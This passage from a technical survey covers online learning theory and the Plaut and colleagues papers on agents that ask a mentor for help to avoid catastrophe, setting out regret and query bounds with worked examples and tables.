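*Online Learning* (2011) suggested studying adversaries whose choices are randomly perturbed, and asked whether this could make classes with infinite Littlestone dimension learnable. In the version that the mentor papers use, the adversary picks a probability distribution at each step, and the state is drawn from it. The distribution must be *σ-smooth*, meaning it gives no set of states more than 1/σ times the probability that a fixed baseline distribution gives it. For example, if the baseline is uniform on [0,1] and σ is 0.1, the adversary can put all the probability on an interval of length 0.1, but not on a shorter one. If σ is 1, every state is drawn from the baseline, and as σ approaches 0, the adversary comes closer to choosing states without restriction.

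Under smoothness, the threshold adversary cannot reliably choose states that the learner is unsure about. Once the learner knows the threshold to within 0.001, the next state has at most a 1% chance of falling in the uncertain interval.

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, proved regret bounds for smooth inputs that depend on the VC dimension and the bracketing number, another measure of the size of a class, rather than on the Littlestone dimension. It remained unclear whether finite VC dimension is enough when the adversary adapts its distributions to earlier events. Their *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) showed that it is, with regret bounds nearly as good as those for learning from a fixed sample.

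When the mentor's policy is in the class, a stronger bound holds. Plaut and colleagues regard it as folklore and include a proof in the 2025 paper. The learner replaces the infinite class with a finite list, chosen so that every policy in the class has a close match on the list. Close means that the two differ on a set of states with a baseline probability of at most 1/T. A smooth adversary can raise this probability to at most 1/(σT) per step, so over T steps the mentor's closest match makes at most 1/σ mistakes on average. For VC dimension d, a list of (41T)^d policies is long enough. Running Hedge on it with η = 1 gives

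expected mistakes ≤ 1.58 · (d · ln(41T) + 1/σ).

For thresholds with σ = 0.1, this is 36 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 44 in a million. The learner needs to know T to make the list but doesn't need to know σ.

With d = 5 and T = 10,000, the list may have 10²⁸ entries, and Plaut and colleagues name the computation this requires as one reason their algorithm isn't ready for use. Research on methods that need less computation continues, most recently with *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026). Smoothness also restricts the environment. If an action always leads to one exact state, the next state's distribution puts all its probability on that state, so it is σ-smooth for some positive σ only if the baseline also gives that state positive probability.

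Both dimensions are defined for two actions. When there are more, the learner can run a separate copy of the algorithm for each action, with each copy predicting only whether the mentor would take that action. The overall limits on mistakes and queries are then the sums of the limits for each copy.

### Paying for the answers

So far the learner has seen the mentor's choice after every prediction, so 10,000 steps take 10,000 answers. Helmbold and Panizza proposed *label-efficient prediction*, in which the learner sees an answer only if it asks, and can ask only a limited number of times. *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) gives matching upper and lower bounds on the regret. With k queries in T steps and N policies, none of which needs to be perfect, the best possible regret is of order T·√(ln N / k).

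In the conference version of the paper, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004) showed that a total of order (ln T)·(ln ln T)² queries is enough to make the average regret vanish eventually. This is about 45 at T = 10,000 and 95 at a million. But with k queries, regret per step falls only in proportion to 1/√k, so after 45 queries it is still about 0.15, before constants and the factor for N.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved their upper bound for one particular algorithm. Plaut and colleagues turned the idea into a general reduction, which converts any algorithm that needs every answer into one that needs about k of them:

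1. Give the algorithm only the record of the steps at which it has asked, and let it predict the mentor's action in the current state.
2. Toss a coin that comes up heads with probability k/T.
3. On heads, query the mentor and add the state and the answer to the record. On tails, add nothing.

If the original algorithm has a regret of at most R(n) after n steps, and R is concave (its growth never speeds up), the new one has a regret of at most

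(T/k) · R(k).

The proof uses *importance weighting*, which counts each mistake at a queried step as T/k mistakes and each mistake at any other step as zero. The learner queries each step with probability k/T, independently of the state and the prediction, so each mistake counts on average as (k/T)·(T/k) = 1. The same holds for the mistakes of any policy the learner is compared with. The expected regret over all steps therefore equals T/k times the expected regret on the queried steps.

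On those steps, the original algorithm receives every answer, as it would in a shorter run with full feedback. Plaut and colleagues check that the adversary in this shorter run is still σ-smooth, which holds because the adversary must choose each state before the coin lands. If the coin comes up heads K times, regret on the queried steps is at most R(K). The average of K is k, so if R is concave, the average of R(K) is at most R(k).

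If the mentor's policy belongs to a class with Littlestone dimension d = 5, R is 5 at every horizon. With T = 10,000 and k = 1,000, the learner makes at most 10 × 5 = 50 mistakes on average. The factor of 10 appears because the coin reveals only one mistake in ten, so the learner may repeat an error about ten times before discovering it. The table compares this case with two harder ones, all over 10,000 steps. The last column uses Hedge and gives regret relative to the best policy, because every policy in that case may make mistakes.

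| Expected queries | Littlestone dimension 5 | VC dimension 5, σ = 0.1 | 32 policies, none perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 420 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 120 | 130 |

In the Littlestone column, the number of queries times the limit on mistakes is always 50,000, so ten times as many queries cut the limit to a tenth. Without a perfect policy, the same increase cuts it only to about a third. Realizability therefore matters a lot to Plaut and colleagues, who write that the usual √T bounds would be too weak for their final theorem about reward.

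A learner that tosses a coin to decide when to ask ignores how sure it is, so it wastes many queries on states where all the policies agree. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) bases the decision on the learner's current predictions. In favourable cases this takes about √T queries, or 100 for 10,000 steps. In the worst case, getting the best possible regret still takes a number of queries proportional to T. This agrees with the earlier lower bound, since T/√k falls to √T only when k, the number of queries, reaches T.

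### Learners that say "I don't know"

A learner can also refuse to guess. Plaut and colleagues mention two such models among earlier work on agents that act cautiously when uncertain. In 2008, Li, Littman and Walsh introduced KWIK ("knows what it knows"). A KWIK learner may answer "I don't know" and then see the correct answer, but any prediction it makes must be right. If answers are noisy, its predictions must be accurate to within a chosen margin, with high probability. The theory limits the number of times the learner says "I don't know".

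If a finite class of N policies contains the mentor's, the learner can predict only when all policies consistent with the mentor's past answers agree, and otherwise say "I don't know". Each "I don't know" then leads to an answer that rules out at least one policy, so the learner says it at most N − 1 times. This bound is far higher than the halving algorithm's log₂ N mistakes, and it is sometimes reached. Suppose each of 1,024 policies brakes in a different single state. In any new state, one remaining policy would brake and the others would drive on, so the learner has to say "I don't know". If the mentor drives on, that rules out only one policy. An adversary can repeat this 1,023 times, whereas the halving algorithm would make at most one mistake. With thresholds on [0,1], an adversary can keep the learner saying "I don't know" forever by always showing a state in the interval where the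 remaining policies disagree.

Cortes and colleagues studied online learning with abstention in 2018. Their learner incurs a loss of c whenever it abstains, and it tries to keep its total loss close to that of the best rule for predicting and abstaining. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.1, a learner that is 95% sure of its prediction should make it, because its expected loss is only 0.05. If the learner sees every answer, it can treat each combination of a policy and an abstention rule as one policy and run Hedge on all of them. The usual bound then limits its extra loss to √((T/2)·ln N), where N is now the number of combinations. This learner may abstain much less often than a KWIK learner, but it lacks the KWIK learner's guarantee of never being wrong.

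### Few mistakes, one of them fatal

All these bounds treat mistakes as equally harmful and assume that none affects the learner's later prospects. If each of the 50 mistakes in the worked example has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 39%. Asking at every step reduces the limit to five mistakes, but a 5% chance of catastrophe remains because this learner sees the answer only after committing to a choice.

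Even 9,000 correct predictions in a row don't guarantee that the next will be correct. Littlestone points out that there is no way to know when the mistakes will come, since the adversary may repeat one harmless state for as long as it likes before showing a new one. A longer horizon doesn't help either if the learner has to ask ever more rarely. With k = T^0.9 queries and Littlestone dimension 5, the limit is 5·T^0.1 mistakes, which is about 13 at 10,000 steps and 20 at a million. Average regret goes to zero while total regret keeps growing, which is why Plaut and colleagues aim for subconstant regret in the 2024 paper.

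A KWIK learner would avoid the fatal mistake if its class contained the mentor's policy. It resembles Kosoy's agent, which acts by itself only when the action passes a check under every remaining hypothesis. But a KWIK learner may never stop asking questions, even with a class as simple as the thresholds, so it isn't guaranteed to need its mentor less over time.

In the two-button example, even the lowest possible limit on mistakes is too high. A class containing only "always press left" and "always press right" has Littlestone dimension 1, so the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake, but that mistake puts the agent in Hell. To prevent it, the agent has to ask before it acts, and it needs some sign of when to ask, such as being in a state unlike those in which the mentor has already helped.

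## Keeping the total chance of catastrophe small, 2024–2025

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, posted in 2024 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, Plaut and colleagues designed an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar states. The agent needs only a class of policies that includes the mentor's and a way to measure the distance between states, whereas Kosoy's agent and Cohen and Hutter's agent need a list of possible environments.

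### Multiplying the chances of survival

At each step the agent sees a state and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff μₜ(s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s at step t, causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Because each payoff is conditional in this way, the product of the payoffs over all T steps is the probability of finishing the run without a catastrophe, even if the steps aren't independent.

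Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent never sees a payoff, just as a surgeon who finishes an operation without incident doesn't find out whether the risk was 1% or 10%. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

The chance of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run is the product of the chances at each step, so small risks add up. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. Its average regret is one in a million, but over a million steps it causes a catastrophe with probability 63%. If the risk per step is 1/T over T steps, average regret goes to zero as T grows, while the chance of catastrophe stays near 63%. Barman and others had earlier studied the geometric mean of payoffs in bandits, a criterion that only requires the average risk to vanish. Plaut and colleagues require the total risk to vanish, so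 they need subconstant regret. A designer who knows T can aim for this by making the risk per step fall faster than 1/T.

The paper's early version defines regret as the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The final version uses the difference between the logarithms of those chances, which is stricter when the mentor performs poorly. If the mentor survives with probability 0.001 and the agent with probability 0.0001, the plain difference is only 0.0009, but the difference in logarithms is 2.3. The logarithm is undefined at zero, so the final version assumes that the mentor's payoff never falls below some positive minimum.

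Under either definition, the agent can only be about as safe as its mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per step has a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one, but only a 37% chance of getting through a million. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

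### When an old answer applies to a new state

Plaut and colleagues call their central assumption *local generalization*. For some constant L, and for all states s and s′,

|μₜ(s, mentor's action in s) − μₜ(s, mentor's action in s′)| ≤ L · distance between s and s′.

Both payoffs on the left are for state s. The assumption limits the harm from doing in s what the mentor would do in s′.

Their example is a spot on an X-ray. If it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot, it is probably also safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. With L = 0.05 per millimetre, reusing the answer adds at most half a percentage point to the risk.

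Under the same assumption, if the mentor's action in s is perfectly safe and the mentor's action from s′ would cause certain catastrophe in s, the payoffs differ by 1, so the states must be at least 1/L apart. An agent that reuses the mentor's answers only over shorter distances can't make this mistake.

The X-ray example fails if the danger rises abruptly for every spot above 3 mm. In their later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would place the two spots on either side of that threshold far apart, since they are not similar. This saves the assumption, but whoever builds the encoding has to know where the jump is, which is the sort of thing the agent was supposed to learn from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues add that the agent only has to find the distance from the current state to the nearest of certain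 earlier states, and needs neither the encoding itself nor the value of L.

For an optimal mentor, local generalization follows from an ordinary smoothness condition. Suppose the payoff of any fixed action changes by at most Lδ between two states a distance δ apart. Let a and a′ be the mentor's actions in two such states, s and s′. Because the mentor is optimal, a′ is at least as good as a in s′. Moving from s′ to s can lower the payoff of a′ by at most Lδ and raise that of a by at most Lδ. So a′ is at most 2Lδ worse than a in s, and local generalization holds with the constant 2L.

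A mentor who isn't optimal may break the assumption, though the theory can accommodate a mediocre mentor more easily than an erratic one. Suppose the mentor treats every spot above 3 mm except those of exactly 3.05 mm. If ignoring a 3.1 mm spot is ten percentage points riskier than treating it, applying the mentor's answer for 3.05 mm to that spot adds 0.1 to the risk at a distance of 0.05 mm, so L must be at least 2 per millimetre.

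### Why similarity alone isn't enough

Local generalization alone doesn't let an agent avoid catastrophe while rarely asking for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's number of queries grows more slowly than the time horizon T, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. Over a long enough horizon, any such agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe in at least one environment where the mentor is perfectly safe.

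In the proof, each state is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The adversary divides the interval into f equal sections and tosses a coin for each to decide which action is right. The right action always has a payoff of 1. The wrong action's payoff is also 1 at the edges of the section, but falls linearly to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, which is as steep as the smoothness condition allows. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the coin tosses can be independent, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent in any other.

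With L = 1, T = 10,000 and 100 sections, the wrong action has a risk of 0.5% in the middle of a section and 0.25% on average. If the agent asks in almost none of the sections and guesses wrong half the time, it takes about 5,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 0.25% each. These risks add up to 12.5, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−12.5), or 4 in a million, while the mentor's is 1.

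This agent could have saved itself with 100 queries, one in each section. The adversary therefore needs more sections than the agent has queries, but not too many, since narrower sections make wrong actions less dangerous. With T sections and L = 1, even an agent that is wrong at every step has about a 61% or better chance of surviving. The proof sets the number of sections, f, to roughly √(QT), where Q is the number of queries. Most sections then contain no query, while the total risk still grows without limit. The typical results for an agent that makes √T queries are as follows.

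| Steps | Queries | Sections | Highest risk of one wrong action | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.05% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 0.0016% | 2% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0004% |

These are estimates with L = 1. The formal proof has much looser constants and would establish very little at 10,000 steps.

The mentor's answers follow no pattern from one section to the next, so knowing L, or even the whole sequence of states in advance, wouldn't help the agent. The possible mentor policies in this construction have a VC dimension of f, which grows with T. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the states are σ-smooth.

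### Asking when the proposed action has no nearby precedent

Their algorithm combines a predictor of the mentor's actions with a rule about distance:

1. The predictor proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent searches its stored answers for the nearest state in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If that state is more than ε away, or there is none, the agent asks, does what the mentor says and stores the answer.
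4. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.

The predictor also needs some randomly timed queries to learn from. In the 2024 paper it is a variant of Hedge.

Suppose a car measures the danger of the road on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.1. The mentor has driven on at 0.30 and braked at 0.41. At 0.42, the predictor proposes driving on. The nearest stored state is 0.01 away, but the mentor braked there. The nearest state where the mentor drove on is 0.12 away, which is more than ε, so the agent asks. If the predictor had proposed braking, the agent would have braked without asking.

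The rule limits the harm from any wrong prediction. If the agent acts by itself, the mentor took the same action in some state at most ε away. By local generalization, the agent's payoff is then at most Lε below the mentor's. If the predictor is right, the agent loses nothing. With M wrong predictions over the run,

total loss in payoffs ≤ M · Lε.

This formula bounds a sum, but it also limits the loss in the agent's chance of survival, which depends on a product. The difference between two products of numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than the sum of the differences between their factors. For example, if the mentor's payoff is 1 at each of three steps and the agent's is 0.99, the products differ by about 0.0297, while the sums differ by 0.03. A total loss of 0.05 therefore means that the agent's chance of survival is at most five percentage points below the mentor's, judged on the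 states the agent visits.

The agent needs both the predictor and the distance rule. The predictor alone keeps M small, but one mistake may be fatal. If the agent uses only the distance rule, it could lose Lε at every step. For L = 1, T = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, these losses add up to 100, which gives no guarantee about the total chance of catastrophe.

Since the agent never sees payoffs, its behavior doesn't depend on them. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent's expected regret in a single run therefore satisfies the bound for every payoff function that meets the assumptions. As with Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the designer doesn't have to define the catastrophe, but the agent also asks for help in unfamiliar situations that are harmless.

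### How many questions the distance rule takes

Plaut and colleagues warn that the agent can ask in a state within ε of an earlier query, so we can't rule out crowded queries by assuming that they are always more than ε apart. In the car example, the agent asked at 0.42 although it had already asked at 0.41.

They separate the queries that the distance rule causes by whether the predictor was right. There can be at most M queries where it was wrong. Where it was right, any two queries with the same answer must be more than ε apart, because otherwise the agent would have found the earlier one and not asked again. In a space of n dimensions and diameter D, the number of points with this spacing is at most of order (D/ε)ⁿ. Adding up the two kinds of query over all actions, together with k random queries for the predictor, gives a total of order

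k + M + (number of actions) · (D/ε)ⁿ.

Suppose there are two actions, states are numbers between 0 and 1, L = 1, and the policy class has Littlestone dimension 5. With k random queries, the predictor makes at most 5T/k mistakes on average. In the table, k = T^(3/4).

| Steps | ε | Mistakes | Limit on regret | Limit on queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 | 1,250 (12.5%) |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 50 | 0.05 | 3,050 (31%) |
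| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 158 | 0.16 | 33,800 (3.4%) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 158 | 0.005 | 95,000 (9.5%) |

From the second row to the last, the run becomes a hundred times longer, yet the limit on total regret falls to a tenth and the agent asks on a smaller share of steps. The predictor makes more mistakes over the longer run, but each does much less harm.

### The bounds of 2024 and their generalization

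In n dimensions, ignoring logarithms and constants, the 2024 paper proves regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) with on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) queries. In one dimension, these are T^(−1/3) and T^(5/6).

That result covers one algorithm. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, turns it into a reduction that works with many predictors. If a predictor makes at most R mistakes with k expected queries, and doesn't use the current step's answer when it predicts, adding the distance rule gives an agent whose total loss in payoffs is at most LεR. If every payoff is at least μ₀ > 0, the agent's regret in logarithms is at most LεR/μ₀. The number of queries has the same form as before, with R in place of M.

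They also use a better predictor. The 2024 paper relied on a bound by Russo and others in which the number of mistakes grows like (T/k)². Importance weighting reduces this to T/k, so that asking on a tenth of the steps multiplies the predictor's mistakes by about 10 instead of 100. With k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) and the number of queries is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, the expressions have these values:

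| Dimensions | Regret, 2024 | Queries, 2024 | Regret, later paper | Queries, later paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 251,000 | 0.10 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 0.53 | 534,000 |

The later settings use fewer queries but have somewhat higher regret, and the reduction allows better settings. The k random queries outnumber those needed to cover the space, so the designer can shrink ε until the two numbers are of the same order. This lowers regret from T^(−1/(2n+2)) to T^(−1/(2n)) without changing the order of the total number of queries. In one dimension, regret becomes T^(−1/2), as in the second and fourth rows of the earlier table. In ten dimensions, shrinking ε makes little difference because covering the space takes so many queries.

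All these settings depend on T. Plaut and colleagues write that standard doubling tricks remove the need to know it. The agent assumes a short run and, each time the run turns out to be longer, starts again with T doubled. This preserves sublinear regret but not, in general, subconstant regret, because the risk from the early short runs stays in the total. In one dimension, the later paper's bounds for runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps add up to about 6.3 times the bound for the first. The total chance of catastrophe therefore doesn't go to zero as the run gets longer, so an agent meant to avoid catastrophe needs a planned horizon.

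### Thresholds without smooth inputs

In their conference slides, Plaut and colleagues say that a policy class that is learnable without catastrophic risk is also learnable with it, given a mentor and the ability to transfer knowledge between similar states. The converse isn't true. An ordinary learner can't learn thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 if an adversary picks each state exactly, but in an appendix to the 2024 paper, they show that an agent with a mentor can still avoid catastrophe.

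The method divides the interval into buckets of length 1/g. The agent asks the mentor the first time it enters a bucket and reuses the answer on later visits. After T/g visits to a bucket, the agent splits it in half. The half that contains the earlier query keeps its answer, and the agent asks again when it first enters the other half. The agent can only make mistakes in a bucket where the mentor's action changes. If an adversary keeps sending the agent to the place where the action changes, the buckets there become narrower and each mistake adds less to the chance of catastrophe.

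One such place can cause losses on at most T/g visits to a bucket of length 1/g, then on at most T/g visits to a bucket half as long, and so on. These losses add up to at most 2LT/g². If the mentor's policy consists of at most K intervals with a constant action in each, regret is at most 2LKT/g². The agent makes at most 5g queries when all states lie between 0 and 1. A threshold policy has K = 2. With L = 1, T = 10,000 and g = 1,000, its regret is at most 0.04 and the agent asks on at most half of the steps. With a million steps and g = 31,623, regret is at most 0.004 and the agent asks on at most 16% of the steps.

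The adversary can still cause the agent to make errors on many steps, but these errors do little harm because they happen close to the threshold, where local generalization makes the two actions almost equally safe. The method works only in one dimension. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether finite VC dimension is enough in general when an adversary picks the exact states.

### Without local generalization

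Without local generalization, a single mistake can be fatal anywhere. Plaut and colleagues prove that this makes the task impossible even when the states are drawn uniformly, which is the smoothest case, and the mentor's policy comes from a simple class. Each policy in this class takes action 1 inside one interval and action 0 elsewhere, so the VC dimension is 2. The payoff is 1 if the agent matches the mentor's action and 0 otherwise.

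The adversary again divides the states into f sections, picks one at random, and has the mentor take action 1 only there. Suppose f is 1,000 and the agent asks 100 times in 10,000 steps. The chance that any query falls in the special section is at most 10%. If none does, the agent has to guess. It will enter the special section about ten times in the run, and if it always takes action 0, it makes a fatal mistake the first time. If it tries action 1 somewhere, it has at most about one chance in 900 of picking the right section. Either way, the probability of catastrophe is about 90%, although the mentor is perfectly safe.

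As runs get longer, with suitable numbers of sections, this probability approaches 1 for every algorithm that asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks to zero. A predictor may make very few mistakes in this environment, since always taking action 0 is right 99.9% of the time. Local generalization rules out this example by requiring the two actions to become almost equally safe near the edges of the special section.

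### How much the assumptions matter

The agent needs a simple class of policies that includes the mentor's, and nobody has such a class for a human driver or surgeon. Suppose the best policy in the class disagrees with the mentor on 1% of steps. The distance rule doesn't depend on the class, so each mistake still adds at most Lε to the regret. But the number of mistakes now grows in proportion to T, so ε must shrink faster than 1/T for total regret to vanish. Even in one dimension, covering the space at that scale can take more than T queries, so the guarantee no longer holds for the whole run.

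The theory also requires a mentor who always gives the same answer in the same state. If the mentor gives one bad answer and the agent stores it, that answer becomes a precedent for every nearby state. The predictor offers some protection, because the agent reuses a stored action only if the predictor proposes it. But if the predictor makes the same error, the loss can be much larger than Lε.

Exact distances may be the hardest assumption to satisfy in practice. Plaut and colleagues compare it to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which is still a major open problem. In the first row of the table above, the predictor may be wrong on 50 steps. If the detector mistakes an unfamiliar state for a familiar one on any of those steps, the bound no longer applies, and that step could have a payoff of 0. The agent can run without knowing L, but the designer needs some idea of it to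 judge how strong the guarantee is. If L is 100 instead of 1, a regret limit of 0.05 becomes 5, which would hold even if catastrophe were certain.

Distances between learned encodings are an obvious substitute. Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, tested a related method on question-answering data, using text-embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers. An adjustable parameter sets how readily their method guesses instead of relying on a person. Their work makes embeddings a plausible tool for deciding when to ask, but it doesn't establish local generalization. Two medical questions that differ only in dose may have very similar embeddings but require opposite answers.

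Regret here is measured in the states the agent itself reaches. Suppose the agent safely turns onto an icy mountain road that the mentor would have avoided, and where even the mentor would have a 10% chance of crashing. If the agent then drives exactly as the mentor would, it has no regret. The later paper's theorem about reward avoids this problem by comparing separate runs.

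## High reward when steps cannot be undone, 2025–2026

The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues guarantees only that the agent will probably survive. It leaves open whether an agent with a mentor can also earn high reward in an MDP with traps and no resets, while keeping both regret and queries sublinear. In a February 2025 preprint, published in final form in 2026, Plaut and colleagues showed that it can. The agent still asks for help whenever the action it proposes has no precedent in a nearby state, but they now prove that it earns nearly as much reward as its mentor.

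### Charging the agent for where it ends up

Regret here compares two independent runs from the same start:

regret = E[Σ r(sₜᵐ, mentor's action in sₜᵐ)] − E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)],

where r is the reward, sₜᵐ is the mentor's state at step t of its own run, and sₜ and aₜ are the agent's state and action. Suppose the mentor drives along a valley and earns 1 per step, while the agent turns onto an icy mountain road where no policy earns more than 0.9. The agent then loses at least 0.1 at every later step, or about 1,000 over 10,000 steps, even if it handles the ice exactly as the mentor would. In Hell it loses 1 at every later step.

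To analyse this difference, Plaut and colleagues add and subtract a middle quantity, the reward that the mentor's action would bring in each of the agent's states. This splits regret into two parts:

- *State-based regret* is the mentor's total in its own run minus the middle quantity. It measures how much worse the agent's states are.
- *Action-based regret* is the middle quantity minus the agent's total. It measures how much worse the agent's actions are in the states it actually visits.

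Action-based regret counts only the immediate reward of each step. On the mountain road, an agent that drives as the mentor would has no action-based regret, so its whole loss comes from being in worse states. Even the wrong turn may add nothing to action-based regret.

### From payoffs to rewards

Let R be a limit on the agent's total loss in payoffs, compared with the mentor's actions in the agent's own states. The theorem requires R to hold for every admissible payoff function, meaning any payoffs between 0 and 1 that satisfy local generalization. It then states that

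regret ≤ (T + 1) · R.

The agent never sees payoffs, so the limit R applies to the same run under every admissible payoff function, and the proof can use whichever of these functions is useful.

For action-based regret, it sets the payoffs equal to the rewards. The agent's loss in payoffs is then its action-based regret, which is at most R.

State-based regret takes more work. Let Δₜ be the largest difference, over all sets of states, between the probability that the mentor is in the set at step t and the probability that the agent is. Both start in the same state, so Δ₁ = 0. If the first step is a fork where the mentor always takes the valley road and the agent does so with probability 0.99, then Δ₂ = 0.01.

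If the agent took the mentor's action at every step from then on, this difference could not grow, because applying the same policy to two distributions of states never drives them further apart. Only the agent's own deviations can increase it. Let αₜ be the most, over all sets X, by which the mentor's action in the agent's state would be more likely to lead into X than the agent's action. Then

Δₜ₊₁ ≤ Δₜ + αₜ, and so Δₜ ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + αₜ₋₁.

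For each step i, let Xᵢ be a fixed set, and let the payoff of an action be the probability that it leads into Xᵢ. At the fork, Xᵢ could be the valley road, so turning into the valley has a payoff of 1 and turning onto the mountain 0. The agent's expected loss in these payoffs equals its contribution to the difference between the two runs. Since the total loss is at most R for any choice of sets, Δₜ is at most R at every step.

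Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a difference of at most R between the two distributions of states lowers expected reward by at most R per step. State-based regret is therefore at most TR over T steps. Adding the R for actions gives the factor of T + 1.

In the earlier example, with a million steps, one dimension and Littlestone dimension 5, R was 0.16 when ε was 0.001, so regret in reward is at most about 158,000 out of a million. Reducing ε to 0.00003 lowers this limit to about 5,000 but requires more queries.

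Rewards don't have to satisfy local generalization. A wrong action loses at most 1 in immediate reward, so the number of wrong predictions also limits action-based regret. In the example, this number is at most 158 on average, a negligible addition to 158,000. The transition probabilities must satisfy local generalization because the proof uses them as payoffs.

A better proof could not remove the factor of T in general. The preprint describes an MDP in which the agent risks a catastrophe at each of T steps and, if it survives them all, earns 1 per step for another T steps. The agent's regret is T times the difference between the mentor's chance of survival and its own. If the agent is one percentage point less likely to survive, it loses 1% of T. Regret in this MDP is therefore sublinear exactly when the difference in survival goes to zero as T grows, so low regret in reward requires subconstant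 regret in safety.

### Why safety in one environment isn't enough

A guarantee about avoiding catastrophe can imply high reward, but in a single MDP it generally doesn't, as Plaut and colleagues point out. Suppose the two-button world has a third button that gives no reward and leaves the agent at Start. An agent that always presses it never enters Hell, but it earns nothing in 10,000 steps, while the mentor earns 9,999.

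This agent has no loss if the payoff is the probability of staying out of Hell, but the probability of entering Heaven is also an admissible payoff. Under that payoff, the mentor's action is worth 1 and the agent's is worth 0 at every step, so the agent's total loss is 10,000. It therefore fails the theorem's condition, which requires a small loss under *every* admissible payoff. In effect, if the mentor would have reached some set of states and the agent does not, the condition treats that as a possible catastrophe.

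The same argument also limits how far the agent can outperform its mentor. If r satisfies local generalization, so does 1 − r, and the difference between the two distributions of states is symmetric. The agent's expected total reward can therefore exceed the mentor's by at most (T + 1)·R. When R is small, the agent does almost exactly as well as the mentor. Kosoy's agent can do much better than a mediocre mentor because it learns which safe actions earn the most reward. The agent of Plaut and colleagues doesn't use the rewards it earns, so it cannot discover that the mentor is forgoing reward.

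### When the agent asks and when it stops

In World L, the left button leads to Heaven. The three states can be placed on a line, with Hell at −1, Start at 0 and Heaven at 1. The mentor always presses left, and the policy class contains only "always left" and "always right". For T = 10,000 and one dimension, the paper's settings are ε = 0.01 and a 10% chance at each step of a random query for the predictor.

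1. At Start, the agent has no stored answers, so it asks whatever the predictor proposes. The mentor presses left, and the agent does the same and enters Heaven.
2. In Heaven, the nearest stored state is Start, at a distance of 1. The agent asks again, although nothing it does there matters. It now has "left" stored for both states.
3. From the next step on, it acts alone if the predictor proposes "left". If the predictor proposes "right", no stored state has that answer, so the agent asks.

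The predictor learns only from its own random queries, so it may keep proposing "right" until the first one, which comes after about ten steps on average. After that, the distance rule causes no more queries. The random queries continue at the same rate until the run ends, for a total of about 1,000. Regret is zero, but a single query at Start would have been enough to achieve that.

The agent therefore doesn't stop asking for help, and after the first few steps it doesn't ask less often as the run goes on. The query rate is lower only when the planned run is longer. In a run of a million steps, random queries would take up 3.2% of steps from the start. The agent is therefore less self-sufficient than the term suggests.

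It also makes the planned horizon essential. The doubling trick that Plaut and colleagues suggest for an unknown T doesn't remove this need, because restarting the algorithm doesn't undo the agent's earlier steps. If the agent has a 0.1% chance of being in Hell after its first thousand steps, it loses on average 0.1% of the mentor's later reward, and this loss grows in proportion to T. The same is true of any agent whose behaviour doesn't depend on T and that has some chance of entering a trap. Its regret per step can be low, but it can't go to zero as T grows.

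### The final bound and the number of dimensions

Theorem 10 combines the guarantee for avoiding catastrophe with the new reduction. If states have n dimensions and the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of VC dimension d,

regret = O( L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d·log T + 1/σ) ),

queries = O( T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ]) ).

L is the local generalization constant, σ describes how smooth the distribution of states is, and D is the diameter of the set of states the agent visits. If the class has Littlestone dimension d instead, the distribution needn't be smooth and the term 1/σ disappears.

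The exponent is below 1 for every n, so both quantities are sublinear in T. Dividing by T gives T^(−1/(2n+2)), which falls very slowly when n is large. With all other factors set to 1, the percentages below apply to both regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

| Dimensions | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps | Steps needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
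| 1 | 10% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 22% | 10% | 3.2% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 46% | 32% | 18% | 10²⁴ |
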